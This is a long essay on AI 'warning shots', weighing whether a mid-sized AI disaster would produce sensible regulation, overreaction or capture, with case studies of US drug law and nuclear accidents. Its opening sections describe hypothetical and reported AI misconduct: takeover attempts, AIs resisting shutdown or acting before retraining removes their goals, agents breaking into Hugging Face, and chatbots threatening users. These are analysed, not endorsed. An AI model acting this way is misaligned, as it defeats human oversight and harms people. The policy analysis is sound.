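# AI warning shots: would a mid-sized AI disaster bring good regulation or overreaction?

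## The idea of a warning shot and the disagreement about it

In AI safety, a warning shot is an event that does limited harm but reveals a larger danger early enough for people to act. One example would be an AI system trying to take over a data centre and its operators stopping it in time. Many people who fear that AI could kill or disempower humanity expect governments to do little until a warning shot happens, and some hope for one. Others expect a disaster to lead to panic, rules that suit the companies they are meant to restrain, or no lasting change.

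Most of the argument concerns mid-sized disasters, which do harm on the scale of a major industrial accident or terrorist attack and fall far short of the collapse of civilisation. In 2022 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, suggested a rough lower bound of an event about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as deadly, or about 300 deaths. The upper bound is vaguer, but the range includes the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 and excludes COVID-19, which was far larger, though people on every side of the argument use it as evidence.

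A near miss can be a warning shot, since it can reveal a great danger without hurting anyone. Some mid-sized disasters would not be warning shots. A fault in self-driving cars, for example, might kill hundreds of people but reveal little about more capable systems. A warning could also come too late. Bensinger worried that a shock might come six weeks before the real catastrophe, when six years would be needed.

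### Where the term comes from

AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* credits the term's first use in the AI safety literature to *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano described a world full of AI systems that have learned to seek influence and that mostly behave well because good behaviour benefits them. From time to time one would fail badly. An automated company might take the money and run, or an automated police system might resist being shut down by its owners. Christiano thought that people would broadly understand the problem but put off expensive remedies until they had "a clear warning shot". He added that if engineers do well at fixing small failures, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

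The phrase is older than that, so the attribution is right at best for writing about AI alone. Nick Beckstead used it more than three years earlier in *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was writing about catastrophes in general, including those from AI, and listed warning shots among the arguments he had heard in conversation that a catastrophe might improve humanity's long-run prospects. Christiano was one of the draft's reviewers.

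Beckstead considered far larger events, with hundreds of millions of deaths, and rejected the argument because he thought people learn lessons that are too specific. The influenza pandemic of 1918 still helps advocates of biosecurity, but it did little to make anyone careful about nuclear weapons. When a commenter suggested that a disaster caused by failed cooperation might teach states to cooperate, Beckstead answered that terrible wars had not made them noticeably better at handling climate change.

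Later writers have defined the term in conflicting ways. The wiki entry *Warning shot* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, requires a global catastrophe and uses "warning sign" for milder events that raise concern. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo defined a warning shot by its effect, requiring that it change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed the risk. He imagined an AI that tried to conquer the world and got no further than North Korea. One commenter replied that by this standard there might never again be a warning shot for any threat to human survival. The commenter thought opinion was more likely to shift through a series of smaller scandals, such as AI employees embezzling funds and AI assistants threatening their users. Kokotajlo agreed that such a series would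 do just as well.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) distinguishes some related terms. A "fire alarm", as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in 2017, creates common knowledge that it is time to act and that acting is socially acceptable; it need not harm anyone. A "Sputnik moment" makes a country change course, typically because a rival has shown a new technical ability. Countries usually react to a rival's lead by racing, and an AI accident that also displayed impressive capabilities could be a warning shot to one audience and a Sputnik moment to another.

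### Why people hope for one

*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, gives the fullest argument that a warning shot could lead to good regulation. Politicians, it argues, find it hard to justify regulating an abstract and improbable technical risk in advance, even when the expected benefit is large. After an incident, advocates can ask them to "respond to demonstrated failures" rather than to act on a forecast. Pauses in development or mandatory oversight, which look politically impossible beforehand, might then at least be discussed. The post cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said he might back much more significant action but first wanted stronger evidence of imminent danger, with enough detail to write rules that would work.

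The same post argues that warning shots are more likely than early writers on AI risk assumed. They pictured one system that would hide its intentions until it could win. Developers now replace their models every few months, so a model that expected to lose its goals in the next round of training might make a clumsy early attempt to win. Models are also very good at some things and poor at others, so one might misjudge its chances. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, readers commented that this was the kind of event the post described.

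At least one AI executive shares this hope, if Stuart Russell's account is right. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told NDTV in *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* that the head of a leading AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. He repeated the story in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, adding that the executive expected no government action without such a disaster. The account is secondhand and the executive is unnamed, and the view would be convenient for someone who meant to keep building AI in the meantime.

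Political scientists have studied the mechanism for decades under other names. Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful, widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. John Kingdon described the policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. A disaster can create the recognition and much of the will, but not the ready proposal, which is a worked-out law or rule that already has backers when the disaster happens. Because drafting takes time and the window is short, legislators tend to use whatever text already exists, whether or not it fits what went wrong.

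### Whether a disaster is necessary

David Krueger, an AI researcher who has followed the subject for more than fifteen years, says many people have told him they hope for a warning shot. He calls this grim and thinks it is mistaken. He says concern about AI has risen throughout those years, and very quickly since the start of 2026, and that job losses could create the will to act even if no AI system goes rogue. He thinks most people care but have not been paying attention, and that a harmless incident or a well-publicised statement can get them to notice.

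Krueger's main argument is that the usual comparisons are misleading. Politicians could wait for a drug poisoning or a plane crash before acting because their own lives were not at stake, whereas a single AI failure might kill everyone, including them. He therefore prefers the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. He notes that after the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament but disagreed over the details.

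That history shows that officials can take an abstract danger seriously, but both governments built the bomb and the disarmament never came. A reader of Krueger's piece raised a different objection, that most people form such beliefs emotionally and will not become alarmed through reasoning. The reader also doubted that the shock had to be a real event, and suggested vivid fictional scenarios instead.

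### Why others doubt that it would help

People on her own side have told Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, many times to hope for warning shots. She thinks they have the order of events backwards, because people experience an event as a warning only if they already hold a view of the danger that the event confirms, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next.

Elmore's example is an AI running life-support machines that decides to minimise costs and suffering by letting several thousand intensive-care patients die. One hospital would report a power cut and another a bad firmware update. Lawyers would look for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have lost interest, and some of the rest might be arguing about end-of-life care. Elmore contrasts this with her reaction to ChatGPT, which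 harmed nobody. She knew enough linguistics to understand what a fluent machine implied, and within months she had left her job and started PauseAI US.

The essayist Gwern Branwen goes further in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), arguing that people have to infer that an event was a warning shot, because they cannot simply observe it. Demanding a warning shot before taking AI seriously is circular, in Gwern's view, because it means promising to believe in the risk once something has convinced you of it. By definition nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who wants to can call it a minor bug. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Everyone knew it could not carry out the threats. Microsoft patched it, and people made memes of it and set its words to music. Investigators of industrial accidents call this pattern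 the normalisation of deviance. After a steel plant explodes, they find a string of earlier faults that the staff had learned to ignore because nothing bad followed.

This argument applies most strongly to harmless events. A mid-sized disaster that killed several thousand people would probably not be ridiculed, but people might still fail to connect the deaths with AI, which is the difficulty Elmore raises.

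After an AI disaster, people may blame the wrong kind of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, and they think it would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to respond. A disaster that people survived would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and companies could draw convenient lessons from it. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping make a bioweapon, for example, companies might argue that a smarter model would have noticed the trick, and ask for freedom to build one quickly.

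Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that engineers would learn much. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA could trace the probable cause to particular wires and a leaky coolant line, because its engineers understood every component. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares still think politicians might use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence, provided that some of them had prepared for it. Their precedent is the 2001 attacks, after which the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. This closely fits Kingdon's account of windows.

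Soares had made the more pessimistic half of this case in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). He argued that COVID-19 had not led governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though that research has few defenders and little money behind it. He saw no reason to expect better with AI, where the commercial interests are enormous. On the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo replied that the pandemic was a single example, and that a government can fail at one task and manage a harder one. The safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah replied that they had never been relying on governments. They expected a warning shot to change what AI companies do, and Shah added that it would make it easier to get particular safety techniques adopted. Another commenter, however, recalled research by Anders Sandberg that supports Soares's argument, to the effect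 that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them.

Bensinger worries that a response could do harm. The strictest rules would probably come in the places with the most careful developers, and so would slow them more than the reckless ones. Many researchers might turn against safety work altogether. A government might take over AI development and do it worse. His general argument is that a good outcome requires getting many things right at once, and a shock makes people more afraid without correcting anyone's understanding of the problem. A hasty law based on a misunderstanding may then be hard to repeal.

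Several of these people gave numbers in 2022, which they described as guesses. Bensinger gave a warning shot in 2023 an 85% chance of having no major effect, a 12% chance of making things much worse and a 3% chance of making them much better. Under Soares's post, Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot at under 10%. If one happened, he gave an 80% chance that it would shift serious resources into safety and a 70% chance that the shift would be enough, which makes 56% for both. Eli Lifland thought at least one warning shot 75% likely but gave only a 0.66% chance that warning shots would turn a losing situation into a winning one. The estimates differ mostly because the forecasters disagree about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. The history of regulation has no bearing on that question, but it is relevant to the step before it, which is how legislators and companies respond in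 the months after people die.

Civil libertarians, many of whom have no view on superintelligence, fear panic and especially emergency powers, which let an executive act without the usual legislative or judicial steps. Governments acquire such powers quickly after an attack and have little reason to give them up. With AI, the obvious ones would be powers to monitor what people ask models and to decide who may use them. Opponents of heavy regulation add that voters see the victims of a disaster but not the medicine or business that a hasty rule prevented, so the harm a rule does gets less attention than it should. Some people who want action on AI share part of the civil libertarians' fear. Beckstead listed a drift towards authoritarian government among the ways a very large catastrophe could spoil the long-term future.

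### Five outcomes and five questions

These expectations come down to five possible outcomes.

- Sensible regulation is preventive reform at a tolerable price: a lasting change that lowers the chance or the harm of a similar or larger disaster. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled ten million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, for instance, Congress phased in double hulls for tankers.
- Overreaction is a response whose costs clearly exceed the harm it prevents.
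- An illiberal response weakens civil liberties, courts or legislatures beyond what the danger requires.
- Capture means that the industry under regulation shapes a rule, or the later weakening of a rule, to its own benefit.
- No lasting change covers the disaster that produces only hearings, and also the law that legislators pass in a hurry and quietly undo.

One disaster can produce several of these outcomes. A legislature may put a sound safety rule and a needless surveillance power into the same bill, and the industry may greatly weaken the safety rule a few years later. Answering narrower questions is therefore often more useful than judging the response as a whole, and the same five questions apply to every case.

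1. Was there a ready proposal? If reform came only where a text and its backers were already waiting, then the hope for a warning shot is really a hope about preparation.
2. How fast was the response, and who wrote it? Speed favours people who already have a draft, and these may be reformers, officials who want more power or the industry's own lawyers.
3. Did it address the actual cause? AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events that hardened European opinion against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, although the disease came from feeding cattle on meat and bone meal.
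4. What did it cost? The bill includes lost liberties and useful things that nobody built, as well as money.
5. What was left ten years later? Some laws contain a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless the legislature renews them, and others fade through repeal or neglect. For the incidents of 2026 nobody can know this yet, so the test is which measures still stand in early December of that year.

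## Medicines: the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962

American drug law is the strongest historical evidence that a disaster can lead to good regulation. In 1937, about a hundred people died after taking a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. Congress then passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress also required companies to prove that a drug works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still enforces both rules.

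### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new treatment for streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a sweet, poisonous liquid found in antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and that the company sent out 633 shipments. Nobody tested it on animals or looked up the published studies showing that the solvent could destroy the kidneys. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives the death toll as 71 adults and 34 children.

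Doctors in Tulsa reported the first deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October, and within days its laboratory identified the solvent as the cause. The laboratory issued a public warning, and the FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to track down the drug. They recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. Holly Elmore worries that lawyers and rival explanations would hide the cause of deaths from AI, but that did not happen here.

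The existing law hardly covered what Massengill had done. The lawyer David Cavers explains in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not prohibit harmful drugs. A company could sell a lethal drug if the drug met its stated strength and carried no false label. The FDA could seize the Elixir only because an "elixir" is supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to seize it. The company's owner pleaded guilty in one federal case and paid $9,300. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* gives the total fine as $26,000, the legal maximum, or about $250 for each death.

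### How the stalled bill became law

A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been before Congress since June 1933. Rexford Tugwell, then Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, had started the work, and FDA officials wrote most of the text with help from outside advisers, including Cavers. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the bill and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

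Many groups opposed the bill. Makers of patent medicines wanted to limit the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once, and in 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to do so. Magazine publishers feared that government quality grades for food would make branded advertising less valuable. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on the residue. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of advertising, and the bill failed in that Congress after the House rejected a compromise on that point by 190 votes to 70 in June 1936. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House had still not acted when the deaths began.

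Cavers, who wanted the bill, conceded that none of its versions would necessarily have saved the victims. The FDA would have had better grounds for seizing the Elixir, but only after it was on sale. The 1933 drafters had kept the existing system, in which the agency policed products already on the market. Cavers thought that a licensing system would have protected people better, but that Congress would never have accepted one.

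After the deaths, Congress accepted something close to it. In the autumn of 1937 Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs, and Representative Virgil Chapman offered a fuller one in the House. The Senate passed Copeland's without debate, and a House committee put Chapman's into the main bill. The final text required a company to send the government its safety tests, ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed labelling for any drug that experts did not generally recognise as safe. The government could refuse if the tests were inadequate or did not show the drug to be safe. If the government did nothing for sixty days, the company could start selling, although officials could extend the period to 180 days. President Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938. The new-drug section took effect at once, while most of the rest waited a year.

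The deaths did not stop the lobbying over the other sections. In March 1938 Congress left advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, under penalties that Cavers considered too weak to deter anyone. On 1 June the House passed the main bill with a clause on court review that the apple growers had fought for. The Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, had warned that keeping the 1906 Act would be better than accepting that clause. Negotiators from the two houses softened the clause at the last moment.

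Historians disagree about how much public anger drove these changes. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) examine what they call the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event shows what an unregulated market can do, the public protests, and politicians respond. Scholars often contrast this narrative with explanations based on regulatory capture.

Daniel Carpenter's later history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010, reviewed in *Asterisk* by a former FDA employee), credits the agency and its allies in Congress with the 1938 law. Newspapers gave the poisonings limited coverage, partly because most of the victims were African American men. Sympathy grew after an official report drew attention to the death of a young white girl. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* adds that the report printed her photograph and her mother's letter to Roosevelt.

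Cavers's account from the time fits this better than it fits the tragedy narrative. By his count, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after Roosevelt signed the Act, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Cavers also thought some new law had been likely all along. If he was right, the disaster mainly improved the law's contents.

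### Thalidomide

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in Europe, Australia and elsewhere gave it to pregnant women. Thousands of them had babies with severe deformities, some with hands and feet growing directly from the shoulders and hips.

In the United States the application went to Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer. The 1938 Act let her refuse it on safety grounds, but she had to keep objecting or the sixty days would run out. She judged the testing inadequate and never approved the drug. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, attributes the escape to luck and a degree of courage that no regulatory system should rely on.

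The escape was also incomplete. The 1938 Act exempted drugs under investigation, and in practice nobody supervised the investigations. Seidman reports that the company gave 1,200 doctors more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took them, and doctors had no legal duty to tell them the drug was experimental. Of these patients, 624 were reported as pregnant, and American women who had taken tablets from domestic sources gave birth to ten deformed babies. Thousands of deformed babies were born abroad, so by comparison this was close to a warning shot for the United States.

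Congress already had a drug bill, but it was mainly about drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who ran the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, had opened an inquiry into those prices in 1959. His hearings later covered monopoly, misleading advertising and the thin evidence that many medicines worked. He proposed making companies license their patents to competitors after three years. By the summer of 1962, his colleagues had removed that proposal and the rest of the bill was in trouble.

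In July the *Washington Post* ran Morton Mintz's story about Kelsey, the FDA "heroine" who had kept thalidomide off the market. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and in October Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously. According to Carpenter, Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked the story to Mintz to help the bill.

The 1962 amendments required a company to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug had the effect it claimed. Before testing a drug on people, the company had to submit its animal results and a plan, and investigators needed the patients' consent. The FDA gained control over the advertising of prescription drugs, and applications no longer took effect automatically if the agency did not respond.

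*Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) argues that these changes would have done little or nothing to prevent the original tragedy. That is true of the requirement to prove effectiveness, since thalidomide was an effective sedative that also caused birth defects. But it is wrong about the rest of the law, because the rules on human testing closed the route by which thalidomide had reached 20,000 Americans, and the end of automatic approval meant that safety no longer depended on one reviewer's persistence.

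The 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness did address an older problem. The 1938 Act had let the FDA go to court over demonstrably false claims, but according to the Milbank Memorial Fund, the agency found it hard to argue against grateful patients. The FDA had once exhibited letters from diabetics thanking the makers of Banbar, an extract of a harmless weed, for saving their lives, alongside each writer's death certificate, dated some months later.

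### What the 1962 amendments cost

The growth in paperwork gives a first idea of the burden. Seidman lists submissions by the drug company Parke-Davis that ran to 27 pages for a product in 1938, 430 pages for one in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, count 233 new chemical entities (compounds never before sold as drugs) introduced from 1957 to 1961, but only 76 from 1967 to 1971.

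The Chicago economist Sam Peltzman tried in 1973 to work out how much of the fall the law had caused and whether patients were worse off. He fitted an equation to figures for 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new compounds from earlier growth in the demand for medicines. He then used it to forecast later years and attributed the gap between the forecast and the actual numbers to the amendments. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) gives the result as a fall from 41 new compounds a year to 16.

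The fall in new drugs would have done no harm if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, doctors would have found out and demand for the new drugs would have dropped. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later, saw little difference, and concluded that little money had been wasted on ineffective drugs. He estimated that the 1962 law saved consumers roughly $100 million a year that they would have spent on such drugs. It cost them $300 million to $400 million a year because they had fewer new drugs and less information, and about $50 million more because competition was weaker. Peltzman compared the net loss to a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions. He also thought Americans would probably be better off accepting a somewhat higher risk of another thalidomide to get major advances faster.

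The weakest step in Peltzman's argument is his test for waste, which assumes that doctors can tell within a few years which drugs work. Seidman doubts that doctors learn much from experience without large controlled trials, and the Banbar letters show how badly patients can judge. By 1984, an FDA review of some 3,400 products from before 1962 had found about 1,000 of them ineffective. Peltzman's expert sources had estimated that less than a tenth of new compounds were ineffective. The figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the rejected products combined older ingredients, but there were clearly more ineffective products on the market than his demand curves implied.

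Grabowski and colleagues object that Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the law. Companies might have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s, or adopted better safety tests without being told to. Thalidomide itself might have made doctors and companies cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott told senators that the number of new drugs would have declined even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Peltzman's partial answer was that American introductions had also fallen by 54% relative to Britain's. Britain had suffered from thalidomide directly and drew on the same science, so neither caution after thalidomide nor a shortage of easy discoveries easily explains the difference.

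At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman answered that an unpublished version of the agency's list showed a significant decline, and Grabowski and colleagues found the same in most academic lists. At the hearings, Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman had mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol later damaged the eyes and abdominal lining of some British patients, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

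The pharmacologist William Wardell offered evidence of delay that the FDA found harder to dismiss. He compared the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971, judged the medical value of each, and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained. By 1974 the director of the FDA's drugs bureau had retracted the agency's earlier denials. Part of the delay had nothing to do with the statute. Staff told Seidman that one suspicious official had been able to block heart drugs, and the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972.

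The delay has since gone, but the requirement to prove effectiveness remains. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. Mulligan cites work by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, who found that this helped patients with minimal loss of safety, although Carpenter has argued that review deadlines led to more safety problems after approval. Asterisk's reviewer, who worked at the agency, says the FDA has lately been the fastest drug regulator in the world. The speedup suggests that much of the early delay came from a slow and understaffed agency. The cost of trials still keeps some drugs for rare diseases from being worth developing.

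### The five questions

| Question | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a ready proposal? | Yes, but it lacked the section that mattered most | Yes, a bill that grew out of an inquiry into prices |
| How fast was the response, and who wrote it? | About eight months after the first deaths; FDA officials and congressional staff, with changes won by industry | About three months after the *Post* story; Kefauver's side and the FDA |
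| Did it address the cause? | Yes, through safety review before sale | Partly, through control of human testing and an end to automatic approval |
| What did it cost? | Apparently little; companies were introducing about 47 new compounds a year two decades later | Fewer new drugs and longer waits, in an amount still in dispute |
| What was left ten years later? | The whole system, which Kelsey later used against thalidomide | The whole system, with the FDA still removing older drugs that did not work |

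The 1938 law was sensible regulation by almost any standard. The 1962 law was probably sensible too, but an overreaction in the way the FDA first applied it. Neither law was illiberal, though Wardell and others thought doctors should make more of the decisions about drugs for their own patients.

The bills that happened to be waiting in 1937 and 1962 had been written for other purposes, with different effects on the two laws. In 1937 reformers had a bill about labels, cosmetics and adulterated food, and within months they added a section to close the gap that the Elixir had exposed. They could do so because the FDA had enforced the old law for three decades and knew exactly where it failed. In 1962 Congress wrote new rules on human testing, but it also required proof of effectiveness, a proposal from Kefauver's hearings, even though thalidomide was an effective drug. Kefauver had set out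 to lower drug prices, but Congress did not revive his patent proposal, and on Peltzman's figures the law raised prices.

Having a bill ready therefore lets reformers pass a law quickly, but they still have to write the provisions that address the disaster, and they may have only weeks to do it. Provisions that fit the disaster poorly can still be useful. Thalidomide gave no particular reason to require proof that medicines work, but that requirement made controlled trials the normal way to test them. It is also the part of the law that economists have criticized most.

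## Nuclear power: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear power had three famous accidents in 32 years, and governments responded to each differently. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released very little radiation, and the United States changed how it trains operators and inspects plants. In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and governments agreed on two treaties within five months. In 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and Germany closed eight of its reactors. The changes to how companies run reactors look like sensible regulation. The closures of working reactors probably caused more deaths than they prevented, mainly because coal power replaced them.

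### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, although the control panel showed it as closed. The operators had no instrument that showed the water level in the reactor, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. They thought the reactor held too much water when it was losing water through the valve, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

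About two million people lived near Three Mile Island, and their average dose from the accident was about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Studies by Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh found negligible effects on health. Two days after the accident, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. That group numbered a few thousand, but about 140,000 people left. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, blames the larger evacuation on contradictory official statements, heavy news coverage and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, which was released twelve days before the accident.

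Three Mile Island was a warning shot, but Americans did not dismiss it the way Gwern Branwen describes. They already feared radiation, which fits Holly Elmore's view of when warnings work. Gwern's argument fits an earlier incident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his colleagues to warn other plants, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

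Two weeks after the accident, President Carter set up the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. In its report that October, the commission blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and a regulator that paid too much attention to equipment and too little to the people using it. It concluded that the accident's main health effect was mental distress, most of it brief.

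The NRC then required better training for operators, clearer instruments and more reliable safety valves. Plants had to report significant events immediately and rehearse their emergency plans with local officials. The agency also stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, expanding a scheme that had begun in 1977. That scheme was a small example of a ready proposal, but most of the new rules came out of the investigations.

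The power companies themselves founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. It sets standards, inspects its members' plants, and compares their performance. Some people now propose a similar inspection body for AI companies.

An industry that inspects itself is prone to capture. INPO probably escaped the worst of it because the companies had good reason to fear one another's mistakes. An accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them, and the NRC could impose rules if INPO failed. INPO also keeps its inspection reports confidential, which makes managers more candid but prevents outsiders from checking its judgements.

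The NRC says these changes significantly improved safety, though it is partly judging its own work. One independent sign is that American reactors produced a little under 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s, largely because they spend less time shut down. No commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since 1979, which is consistent with the other evidence but proves little by itself because meltdowns are so rare.

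### Did the accident end American reactor building?

People often say that Three Mile Island ended nuclear construction in the United States. Many companies did cancel planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and the NRC approved no new ones until 2012.

The timing does not support the strong form of this claim. Utilities ordered a record 41 reactors in 1973 but only about a dozen in the four years before the accident, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. The 1973 oil crisis had slowed growth in electricity demand, interest rates were rising, and reactors were taking longer to build and costing more. The long gap in approvals also occurred partly because no company applied to build a new reactor between the late 1970s and 2007.

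The accident did affect reactors that companies were already building. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and then changed its requirements, so companies had to alter half-finished plants while paying interest on their loans. The new emergency rules also gave local governments something close to a veto. On Long Island, the county and the state refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant, and its owner gave up a finished reactor that had cost more than $5 billion.

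US utilities completed and brought into operation about fifty reactors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The accident probably made some cancellations more likely and a later revival harder, but orders had already collapsed. In France, a state-owned utility kept building reactors through the 1980s to reduce the country's dependence on oil.

### Chernobyl and the two conventions

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, during a badly run safety test. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and in 2005 a group of United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people at first and more than 200,000 later.

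Soviet authorities told other governments nothing about the Chernobyl accident for two days. On 28 April workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected unusual radiation, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Swedish officials pressed for an answer. The Soviet delegation gave a full account in Vienna on 25 August. On 26 September member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two binding conventions there.

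The Convention on Early Notification requires a country to promptly tell the states at risk about an accident whose radiation could cross its borders, and to give the time, place and nature of the release. The Convention on Assistance sets out how a country can ask for help, who directs the helpers and who pays, but it does not oblige anyone to send help. Neither convention regulates how countries design or run reactors.

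The Option Space attributes the speed mainly to the IAEA, which had both nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty, and which already counted the Soviet Union as a member. Neither side in the Cold War would readily have trusted a conference called by the other. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have used its veto there, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development did not include the Soviet Union. By comparison, campaigners for a ban on landmines needed fourteen months to get their treaty in the 1990s, even with a fast-track process.

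The experts who drafted the conventions that summer could also build on voluntary guidelines the IAEA had published, on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting cross-border releases in 1985.

The other two accidents show that having an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was not enough to produce binding agreements. The agency existed in 1979, when France and the Netherlands sent observers to Three Mile Island and several other countries reviewed their own rules, but nobody negotiated a treaty. No significant radiation had crossed a border, and American regulators could fix the faults themselves. The IAEA responded by offering voluntary safety reviews on request. After Fukushima, which received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, member states agreed only on a non-binding action plan. By then the most obvious gap in international law had closed, and most of the radiation had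 blown out over the Pacific.

The 1986 request was also easy to accept, because promising to report an accident required little of governments, while safety standards would have forced some of them to spend money or close reactors. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, and under it they review one another's reports but face no penalties. When Switzerland proposed strengthening the convention after Fukushima, the United States and others objected, and the effort ended in 2015 with a non-binding declaration.

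Chernobyl also changed how operators ran plants. In 1989 nuclear companies from both sides of the Cold War followed the model of INPO and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect one another's plants. Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the Chernobyl type so that they shut down faster and were less prone to a power surge. The Soviet Union put Chernobyl's three undamaged reactors back into service, and the last of them ran until 2000. Italy's reactors were of different designs from Chernobyl's, but the country closed all of them by 1990, after a referendum.

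### Why Germany closed reactors after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami 13 to 15 metres high cut the power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but had not strengthened its defences. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament later blamed collusion between the company, the regulators and the government, which means that regulatory capture had helped to cause the disaster.

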